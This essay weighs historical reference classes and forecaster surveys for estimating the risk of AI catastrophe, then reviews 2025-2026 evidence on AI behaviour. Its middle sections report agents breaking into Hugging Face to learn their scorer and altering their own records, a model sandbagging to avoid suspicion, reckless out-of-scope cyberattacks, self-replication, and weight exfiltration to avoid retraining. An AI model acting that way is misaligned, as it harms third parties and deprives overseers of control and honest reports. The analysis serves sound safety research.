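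The divisions are easier to judge if we write the estimate as q × 50%, where q is the chance that AI affects us as humans affected large mammals. Dividing among great apes sets q at 1/8, and dividing among primates sets it at 1/450. Setting q at 1/2 would give an estimate of 25%. Because q depends on what AI can do and what it pursues, counting apes tells us little about it, and using the count to set q is an inside-view judgment even though it looks like simple counting.

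The 1/450 figure is hard to defend for AI at least as capable as people across most intellectual work. Lemurs can't plan a hunt or make a spear, and the abilities AI would share with them aren't the ones people fear. Dividing by eight is more reasonable, because the other great apes are also clever and didn't displace their neighbours. But as Freitas-Groff notes, humans, the exception, are probably also the most intelligent species, so something even more intelligent could be worse.

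The figure for humans alone also varies a lot by region. People seem to have eliminated 62% to 80% of large mammals in Australia and the Americas, where they arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees this as a rough analogy for how quickly AI appears. If AI improves slowly, people might adapt, as Africa's large animals may have done.

### Defects and incidents

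The other technological classes have a similar problem. American manufacturers or regulators recalled about 59% of car models within fifty years of production, but the chance that a given piece of meat kills someone through a defect is about 1 in 5 billion on Freitas-Groff's assumptions. Both figures are in the product class, which averages 2.3%. A forecaster has to decide whether a catastrophic flaw in AI is more like a defect that leads to a car recall or one that makes a piece of meat deadly, and that decision affects the estimate much more than the data do.

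For AI systems to date, he extrapolated from the deaths in a database of AI incidents to an incident that kills eight billion people. The estimated yearly chance was zero with a normal distribution and between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 10,000 with a Pareto distribution, which allows for rare, enormous events. None of the distributions passed a test of fit, and he warns readers not to rely on them. The geometric mean for this class is higher than the arithmetic mean only because he replaced the zeros before calculating it.

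The choice of trial also matters. About 0.03% of AI companies founded since 1982 had reported a critical incident, one that killed or nearly killed many people or caused serious disruption on a national scale. If each of those companies faced the same risk again, independently of the others, the chance of at least one critical incident would be 99%. Both figures come from the same data, but the first would suit a forecast about one company and the second a forecast about the whole industry.

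### The share of resources AI might control

The classes rank very differently for control. Species have the highest arithmetic mean for extinction but the lowest for control, at 6% over fifty years. The mean for control is 14% for inventions, 20% for governments and corporations, and 31% for trends in automation.

The species figure is low partly because Freitas-Groff again divided the human record among apes and primates. It also depends on how we measure human control. People use about half the world's land, according to one of his sources, but people and their domesticated species make up only 0.016% of global biomass. The first figure is about 3,000 times the second. Land use is surely closer to people's worries about AI, since a system could control a country with little physical mass.

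The other classes measure different things. For inventions, the 14% is the chance that a major invention transforms the world, as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. The automation estimates extrapolate how much work machines could do. They are little help in estimating the risk of losing control, because a company that automates 90% of its accounting can still be firmly under its owners' control.

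Across the four classes, Freitas-Groff gives an arithmetic mean of 16% and a geometric mean of 26% for AI's share after fifty years. The 26% looks doubtful because the same table gives geometric means of 0.8% after ten years and 3.3% over AI's whole lifetime, and the lifetime share is unlikely to be only an eighth of the fifty-year share. The arithmetic means rise more plausibly with time, from 14% to 16% to 33%, so the 16% is safer to use.

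The geometric mean for governments and corporations also depends heavily on one measure, the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some state. Freitas-Groff counts them as a resource that states control, although citizenship does not give a state almost total control over a person. With equal weights, removing this measure would lower the class's geometric mean from about 60% to 34% before any adjustment for time.

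He was surprised that control came out so much more likely than extinction. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because AI can gain control of 16% of resources gradually and with people's consent, whereas extinction requires everyone to die. It still seems right that control is more likely, because all the records contain many more cases of one party gaining power over another than of one party wiping another out.

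### The missing record of wars and conquests

The study does not include wars or conquests as a reference class. Governments and corporations are its closest classes to rival agents, but Freitas-Groff measures what they own or employ rather than what happens to their opponents. His measure therefore leaves out a government's power to invade.

He considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples, including a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out, but left it out because much of this was absorption or assimilation rather than extinction. That was a good reason to exclude it from the estimate for extinction, but not from the one for loss of control, because people who survive by adopting a conqueror's language have often lost control of their land and institutions.

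The historical record can partly fill the gap for control. In Fazal's count, 50 of 207 states died violently between 1816 and 2000. If all of them had existed for the whole period, a state's chance of violent death would have been about 7% over fifty years, close to the 6% for species. The real average rate was higher because many of the states existed for only part of the period, but the rate has been nearly zero since 1945. This estimate is rough, but no rougher than the one for species.

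No war has caused human extinction, so turning the record of wars into a probability of extinction would again depend on the prior. The record also can't give a rate at which conquerors exterminate whole peoples, because nobody has a complete list of the defeated. Some conquests are also hard to assign to a class. Steinhardt (2022), in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, notes that disease caused most of the deaths in the European colonization of the Americas. A forecaster could count those deaths under rival agents, because conquerors brought the disease, or under organisms, because a virus caused them.

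### How often something kills 1% of humanity

Steinhardt mainly studied mass death, which Freitas-Groff didn't estimate. He combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and looked for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population (more than 80 million people today) in less than a decade. He found 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year, and all were epidemics, wars or famines.

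The yearly rate of events was roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of people killed. The rate for events that kill 10% is therefore about 0.2% a year. Over fifty years, these rates imply a 64% chance of at least one event that kills 1% of people and about a 10% chance of at least one that kills 10%.

The pattern must break down somewhere between the worst events on record and extinction. Setting r at 100% gives an extinction risk of 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000, and at that rate humanity would almost certainly not have lasted 200,000 years.

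Steinhardt's list, including events before 1500, has eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Wars belong to the rival-agent class and epidemics to the organism class, while famines mostly came from bad weather and bad government. No technological accident came close to the threshold. A forecaster who classes AI as a tool therefore starts with no past cases of mass death, although people used tools in all five wars.

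Steinhardt accepted that the good record of other technologies should lower the estimate for AI, but noted that almost none of them can copy themselves, adapt and coordinate in groups. The base rate gave him a 5% chance of an event that kills 10% of humanity in the next 25 years, and he expected AI to add another 10 percentage points. Those 10 points are a personal judgment, since the count behind the base rate includes no AI.

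### What forecasters have estimated

Forecasters who are free to use any evidence give estimates that differ almost as widely as those from different reference classes. The largest comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament counted any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

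The teams' written explanations mostly cite base rates as a reason for low estimates. One team thought killing nearly everyone would be so hard to organise that it was very unlikely even on the broadest reading of the base rate. Another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. A third compared people in remote places to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate. That comparison uses the organism class, but it would have been less reassuring if the team had chosen moas, which humans hunted to extinction.

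Sceptics also used the record of AI researchers, who had often promised human-level machines too early. Some participants therefore doubted that such machines would arrive in time to hurt anyone. A survey after the tournament partly separated this doubt from the others by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do.

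Discussion doesn't seem to narrow the disagreement much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers a later project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, but both groups were forecasting the same outcome, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than 150.

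#### Were the more accurate forecasters more worried?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the following period superforecasters again underestimated progress more than AI experts did, as did the public.

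This counts against using past unmet promises about AI as a base rate. It doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, because someone can correctly predict how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it kills people. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

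Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. For the same reason, a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will have an excellent record until a catastrophe happens.

#### The estimates of 2026

Newer estimates concern mass death rather than extinction. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts answered questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for a world where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

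| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two scenarios differ in capability rather than in class, but the slow one comes close to describing a tool. The estimate for 2100 is five times higher in one scenario than in the other, a much smaller gap than those between classes in Freitas-Groff's study. Experts may be averaging over several analogies, or they may not be using reference classes much.

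Without assuming either scenario, the experts put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, and of one from any cause at 10%. Steinhardt's rate of 0.2% a year would give about 14% from all causes over the same 74 years. The experts' total is slightly lower, even though they attribute about half of it to AI, which played no part in the history behind Steinhardt's rate.

AI models give higher risk estimates than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard combining forecasts from four leading models. On September 10, 2026, their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The dashboard also includes forecasts of AI-enabled human disempowerment, which is closer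 to loss of control.

Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well AI does on other kinds. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a very untraditional question. The models were probably also trained on many of the human forecasts, so if their forecasts matched the human ones, that would be weak evidence that either is right.

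Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that setting a deadline and waiting, the usual way to test a forecaster, is little use for predictions of human extinction. He thinks we may learn something about the larger risks from smaller losses of money or life, which we can observe. The expert panel's survey included one question of this kind, on whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, would come by 2031. People will be able to score that forecast, but the tournament gives little reason to think that whoever does best on it will also be right about extinction.

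## Which class do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 resemble?

The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 resemble both faulty tools and rival agents. People had assigned nearly all the tasks that led to trouble, as they would with a tool, but some systems pursued those tasks as a rival agent might, by working for days, dividing up the work and planning how to fool whatever would score them. They resemble organisms least. Some can copy themselves to other computers when prompted to, but tests so far don't show a copy surviving for long while people try to remove it.

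Most of this evidence comes from training runs and security tests, often with the safeguards of released products switched off. It shows more about what the systems can do than about how often they do it in ordinary use.

### Autonomy

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that agents can complete by themselves, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate from January 2026 that this length doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. Agents can also run for many hours of actual time. In four security incidents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed in September 2026, each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

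The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved many agents at once. Two METR staff members and a researcher from the safety organization Redwood Research investigated it at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. An estimated 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into through that flaw, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some discovered that they could leave each other messages.

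Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. No human directed them. One agent passed its notes to another with a larger budget, which then sent out hundreds of assignments.

Their apparent motive was to learn how ExploitGym would score them. The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for finding the answers the wrong way. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30 for task solutions or other agents' transcripts. These figures are less certain than the number of attackers. The investigators had only six days on site, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read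 most of the transcripts.

However, the agents depended completely on computers that other people ran. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and some of them decided to wait for access to return.

A defective tool could explain most of the break-in. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and failed to isolate the agents, and hundreds of them then went wrong in the same way. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single research model. The organism class explains less, because the attack spread to agents that OpenAI had already started and didn't create new ones.

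The agents planned and delegated as a rival would, they knew that the attack was outside their task, and none of them alerted a human. But a rival with its own aims would probably have tried to hide from people, and these agents very rarely reasoned about doing so. A few showed scruples. When one asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering.

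Repeating the test with only solvable tasks would help distinguish these explanations. If the agents did their tasks and ignored the board, the impossible tasks probably caused the earlier behavior. If they still collected access that none of their tasks required, they would look more like rivals.

It is harder to explain why the agents helped each other at their own expense. Some ran experiments for the group that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and one went ahead after another agent asked it to accept "permadeath". A tool that only maximized its own score wouldn't do this, though soldiers and worker bees do comparable things. However, many of the volunteers thought they had already been disqualified or had nearly used up their budgets, so they had little to lose. One researcher also said OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. If the same model didn't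 volunteer without that training, the helping would be a trained habit rather than loyalty to a group.

### Goal-directedness

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave identically to one whose goal is a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to tell the two apart.

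Researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on made-up documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

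| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's choice depended heavily on which outcome it expected the grader to reward, which is what goal-directedness means. A machine with a fixed habit would have broken its promise equally often in both cases. Another test used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

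These results cover only coding tasks, and a model may seek reward there but not in ordinary conversation. A model's goals can also come from its instructions, whereas a human rival doesn't usually adopt a new goal just because someone supplies it in writing. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that goals in the prompt significantly influenced how often GPT-5 deceived people.

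All three classes can explain reward-seeking. On the tool account, training rewarded the wrong behavior and the model learned it. On the organism account, training selected whatever traits scored well, as a breeder would. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test this account. On the rival account, the model tries to score well to protect some other aim, perhaps by avoiding changes to itself.

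Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, because both behave differently when their beliefs about the grader change. Researchers could instead observe what a model does when it believes that no grader can affect it any longer. If it then pursued the same aim across many unrelated tasks, and nobody had assigned that aim, it would resemble a rival agent.

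#### Recklessness in security tests

The four incidents that Anthropic assessed show strong goal-directedness within a narrow range. Claude models were prompted to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

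Anthropic found that the models pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and were biased in interpreting evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempts at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the task. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

The models responded differently to evidence that they should stop. When Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. Mythos 5 usually continued unless the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped its original attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most reruns.

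A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also went wrong, though this time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

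Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated this attack in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

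A defective tool could behave like this if training had taught the model to answer questions about harm properly but had not carried over to long, difficult tasks, which AISI suggests as a possible cause. A rival could also know that an attack is harmful and not care, but a sensible rival would be unlikely to admit the harm when asked. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, which is some evidence for a rival.

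Researchers could test this by changing the audience but not the evidence. If the model denied the harm mainly to people who could stop the attack, it would be behaving like a rival. If its answers changed with the wording in ways that served no purpose, a fault would be the more likely explanation.

### Replication

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tests the skills that a self-copying system would need, such as obtaining computing power, copying its weights (the numbers that training sets) and staying in operation. RepliBench reports that in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. That is a low standard, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of tries meets it. RepliBench also scored the skills separately and never required a model to combine them. If a system had to complete four steps in a row,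 each with an independent 7% chance of success, it would succeed about once in 40,000 tries.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) counts a copy as self-replication only if the system made it without human help and the copy can do everything the original can, including copying itself again. One model met this standard in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to a second computer.

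Air and colleagues required the model to break into the second computer as well. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

| Model | What it copied | Runs in which it didn't refuse | Share that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | A Qwen model | 36 | 6% |
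| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | A Qwen model | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out only nine months after Opus 4. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt on a computer in Canada and copied itself to computers in the United States, then Finland, then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human intervention.

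The researchers had made this much easier than it would be outside a test. They told the model to copy itself and gave it the address of each target. Every target had one simple flaw, no other defenses and the costly hardware needed to run the model. The researchers ended the chain after three copies, while the last was still running, so the experiment doesn't show how long a copy would survive.

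The reproduction number, R, of a self-copying system is the number of suitable computers a copy reaches before it is removed, multiplied by its success rate on each, so the success rates above aren't enough to calculate it. At a 33% success rate, a copy would have to reach more than three suitable computers for R to exceed 1. At the third computer in another chain, the larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6 of the 94 runs in which it didn't refuse, and at that rate a copy would have to reach about 16 suitable computers. The model refused in another 327 runs, though rewording the prompt could get around such refusals.

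An AI system may have enough time to copy itself before it is detected, since a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. They expect the main difficulty to be finding computers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough. They didn't test this, so R for current systems outside the laboratory is unknown.

The copying in these tests fits a tool best, because a person had asked for it. Air and colleagues also cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that no model tried to copy itself spontaneously in its evaluations, even as success rates on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But in a 2025 study that gave models access to a group of computers, more than half tried to replicate when the operation they were running came under strain. The copying in a 2024 experiment looks more like a rival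 trying to protect its values than an organism reproducing. Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents which said that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% of trials without those documents.

Researchers could distinguish the classes by varying the reasons a system has to copy itself. A tool should copy itself only when asked, and a rival should do so when copying serves its aims. Something like an organism would keep copying itself without a request or a purpose, as long as it had computers to run on.

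Organisms also pass on variations. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that copies its weights file replicates without evolving in Darwin's sense, because the copy is perfect. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did pass on methods, though. Two of them separately invented personal mailboxes on the message board, and another read about the idea and copied it. A later group found the board and adopted its system for signing messages.

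Notes passed from one AI agent to the next are closer to human culture than to genetics, but selection can act on them even when the model's weights never change. This matters for the dispute over whether AI could evolve like a pathogen. Researchers could test whether such a culture can adapt to defenses by giving new agents the notes of earlier ones and measuring whether each generation becomes harder to remove.

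### Strategic adaptation

The Hugging Face attackers spent much of their effort anticipating an overseer. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts were clearly interested in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. Højmark and colleagues cite a more deceptive case from an Anthropic report. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Apollo Research found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

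Some models also anticipate their own training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its present actions will affect later versions of itself. It did this unprompted, in test scenarios that didn't mention training. For example, it might reason that misbehaving now would make it more likely to misbehave later. The model was protecting what it took to be its developers' intended goals, but a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over.

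Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this habit came from reward-seeking during training. If so, it began as a fault we might expect in a badly trained tool, though it could still give a model an ability that rival agents have.

The models often wrongly predict how they will be scored. The agents that attacked Hugging Face feared a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's scorer didn't review transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. They also made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript would have read. OpenAI describes a similar mistake in its own tests, where a model may correctly recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

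A model can also mislead an overseer without trying to, which can do as much damage as lying but needs a different fix. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

#### Are newer models safer, or better at spotting tests?

In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulation, Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than all three, never attacked.

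The newer Claude models were also more likely to say that someone might be testing their alignment, and models that say so generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of Opus 5.5's apparent improvement. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust its results.

Recognizing a simulation can also make a model more willing to cause harm. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model may attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt, but hold back if it thinks it is being evaluated. Neither result shows how the model would behave if it believed that the target was real and nobody was watching.

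A system in any of the three classes could show restraint only in tests. A tool might have learned to respond to features typical of tests, as Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test. In an organism, selection during training could have favored such a response without any planning by the model. A rival would hold back because it expected misbehavior to have consequences.

Højmark and colleagues teach two copies of a model opposite beliefs, and they suggest using this method to study other tendencies. Researchers could teach one copy that developers retrain any model that attacks during a test, and teach the other that developers never do this. If only the first copy refrained from attacking, it would be adapting strategically, as a rival does. If both refrained whenever a scene looked like a test, the restraint would be a trained response. Snapshots from earlier in training could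 then show whether the restraint had spread as developers penalized attacks in similar tests.

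## How should a forecaster choose or combine the classes?

A forecaster who isn't sure which class AI belongs to can reject all three, pick the best one, or combine them. Rejecting all three is harder than it seems, because people who give up base rates usually still rely on unstated comparisons. No single class fits AI well enough to use alone. Combining them is usually better, but the forecast then depends mostly on how much weight the most dangerous class gets, and that weight can't be derived from the historical records.

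### The case against using any class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. A forecaster can derive it from past cases, derive it from a theory of how the outcome comes about, or ask the sceptic to trust someone with a good forecasting record. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

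Narayanan and Kapoor accept that we can estimate asteroid risk by combining past cases with theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts much larger than any they have seen. We have no equivalent cases and theory for AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

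They object to using the estimates in public policy. A government that restricts the release of AI models, for example, owes an explanation to the people it hurts, and a forecaster's hunch isn't enough. They don't mind researchers forecasting AI risk, or companies using the forecasts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could end humanity, objects in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) to people using a reference class to end a discussion. He accepts that this can be reasonable for homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. A student who insists that this time will be different probably isn't worth listening to, because each essay is much like the ones before it.

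People arguing about AI can't agree on the reference class. One contributor to LessWrong put AI that rapidly improves itself in a class with prophecies of a new world, which have always failed. The economist Robin Hanson put the next great change in a class with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said he could just as well choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that anyone who expected things to go on much as before would look far too cautious. He called this "reference class tennis". Whatever happens with AI, someone will be able to claim afterwards that they had chosen the right class.

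Yudkowsky's essay suggests that the past cases in a class should be about as similar to the new case as they are to each other. A new tram line passes this test among rail projects, but AI fails it in all three classes because airliners, rats and states are each much more like others of their kind than like a language model.

Critics also complain that people choose analogies selectively. Someone who worries about AI might compare training it to raising a baby chimpanzee, which can be charming for years and then maul its keeper. They could equally have chosen a golden retriever, which would leave the opposite impression. The chimpanzee is a single example, so it shows that a careful upbringing can fail but not how often.

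### Why forecasters use them anyway

Tetlock answers that events usually look more unusual than they are. He applies this to the collapse of the Soviet Union, the Arab Spring and Greece's possible exit from the euro. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction caused by AI is far more unusual than any of these. They are probably right, because there have been many revolutions and no human extinctions. Their reply is weaker for loss of control, since people have often lost control of their institutions to other people.

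Freitas-Groff makes a more modest claim. He notes that on some accounts, reference classes are the best starting point for a forecast even when they feel unintuitive, and he encourages readers to adjust his figures. He concludes that the classes give a reason for concern that doesn't rest on speculation, but that most of them don't support a probability of disaster above 50%. This is a useful reply to someone who is certain that disaster will or won't happen, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 0.1% and 5%.

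A common alternative to analogies is to extrapolate from present trends. For example, companies train AI to be helpful and customers prefer systems they can trust, so a forecaster might expect future AI to fit into society fairly well. Defenders of analogies answer that this is also a comparison, though one that is harder to notice, because it assumes that future AI will be like present AI in the ways that matter.

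When someone states a comparison openly, others can say where it fails. One obvious difference between a chimpanzee and a retriever is that people domesticated dogs through thousands of years of selective breeding but never domesticated chimpanzees. We can then ask whether training AI is more like breeding an animal or raising one, and look for evidence.

Rejecting every comparison also makes it too easy to win an argument. A forecaster who is told that governments have usually controlled rebellious populations can answer that AI will be more capable than any rebel. One who is told that new technologies run into bottlenecks can answer that a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way around them. Each answer may be true, but because "AI is different" can be said in response to any record, a forecaster who says it needs separate evidence that AI is different in the way they claim.

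Governments also can't avoid the question by refusing to use numbers. As Carlsmith observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, our actions often amount to bets about the future, even when nobody has made a forecast. A government that allows a risky release because it distrusts all the estimates is betting that the risk is tolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger against a single number presented as authoritative than against several estimates whose assumptions can be inspected.

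### Four criteria for choosing a class

A good reference class shares a causal mechanism with the new case and records the same outcome. It also includes all the trials, not just the memorable ones, and people have used it to make successful predictions before. None of the three classes does well on all four criteria.

#### A shared mechanism

Muehlhauser (2013) argues in *Model Combination and Adjustment* that base rates work best when the past cases have a similar causal structure to the new one. His example is the speed of computer processors, which had risen for decades through several changes of hardware. Extrapolating that trend suggested that speeds would keep rising, but reasoning about energy use and heat suggested that they would stall around 2005, and they stalled in 2004.

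A researcher who checked the chip industry's own forecasts was not sure that this case is as clear a win for the inside view as it looks. The industry had correctly identified the problem and when it might become critical, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress would stall, and the industry went on publishing speed targets that were far too high. Engineers who knew the mechanism could see what might go wrong, but not whether somebody would find a way to fix it.

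Each class shares a mechanism with AI only under a certain condition. The record of tools is relevant if AI's faults show up in tests and early use, where people can correct them. The record of organisms is relevant if AI can copy itself faster than people remove the copies. The record of rival agents is relevant if AI has aims that conflict with ours and can plan around our resistance. We need to know about AI itself to decide which condition holds, so we can't choose a class by shared mechanism without an inside view.

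*Multitudinous outside views* makes the same point about predicting how long a dictator will live. A forecaster might start with the lifespans of all dictators, then narrow the class to dictators of small countries, and then to those with nuclear weapons who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear program, which leaves only one member. Each step depends on a theory of what keeps dictators alive, so someone with a different theory would have narrowed the class differently.

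#### A matching outcome

The tool class includes deaths and damage, but no human extinction and no technology that took lasting control of institutions. The rival-agent class is the best match for loss of control, because a conquered state loses control of its institutions. Coups match less well than they seem to, because a coup can count as successful once its leaders have held power for a week.

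Organisms are the only class that includes extinctions, though only of species other than humans. Many of those species died out because other organisms ate them. AI does not need to eat, so this class resembles human extinction more closely than it resembles the way AI might cause it.

A forecaster could reasonably use rival agents for loss of control and give organisms more weight for extinction.

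#### A complete count of trials

Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* is a good model because it states a threshold (1% of the world's population killed within a decade) and counts everything that meets it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on LessWrong, lists thirteen ways in which superintelligent AI could go wrong and pairs each with historical precedents. This is a good way to show that such failures can happen, but it can't give a rate because it leaves out the cases in which nothing went wrong.

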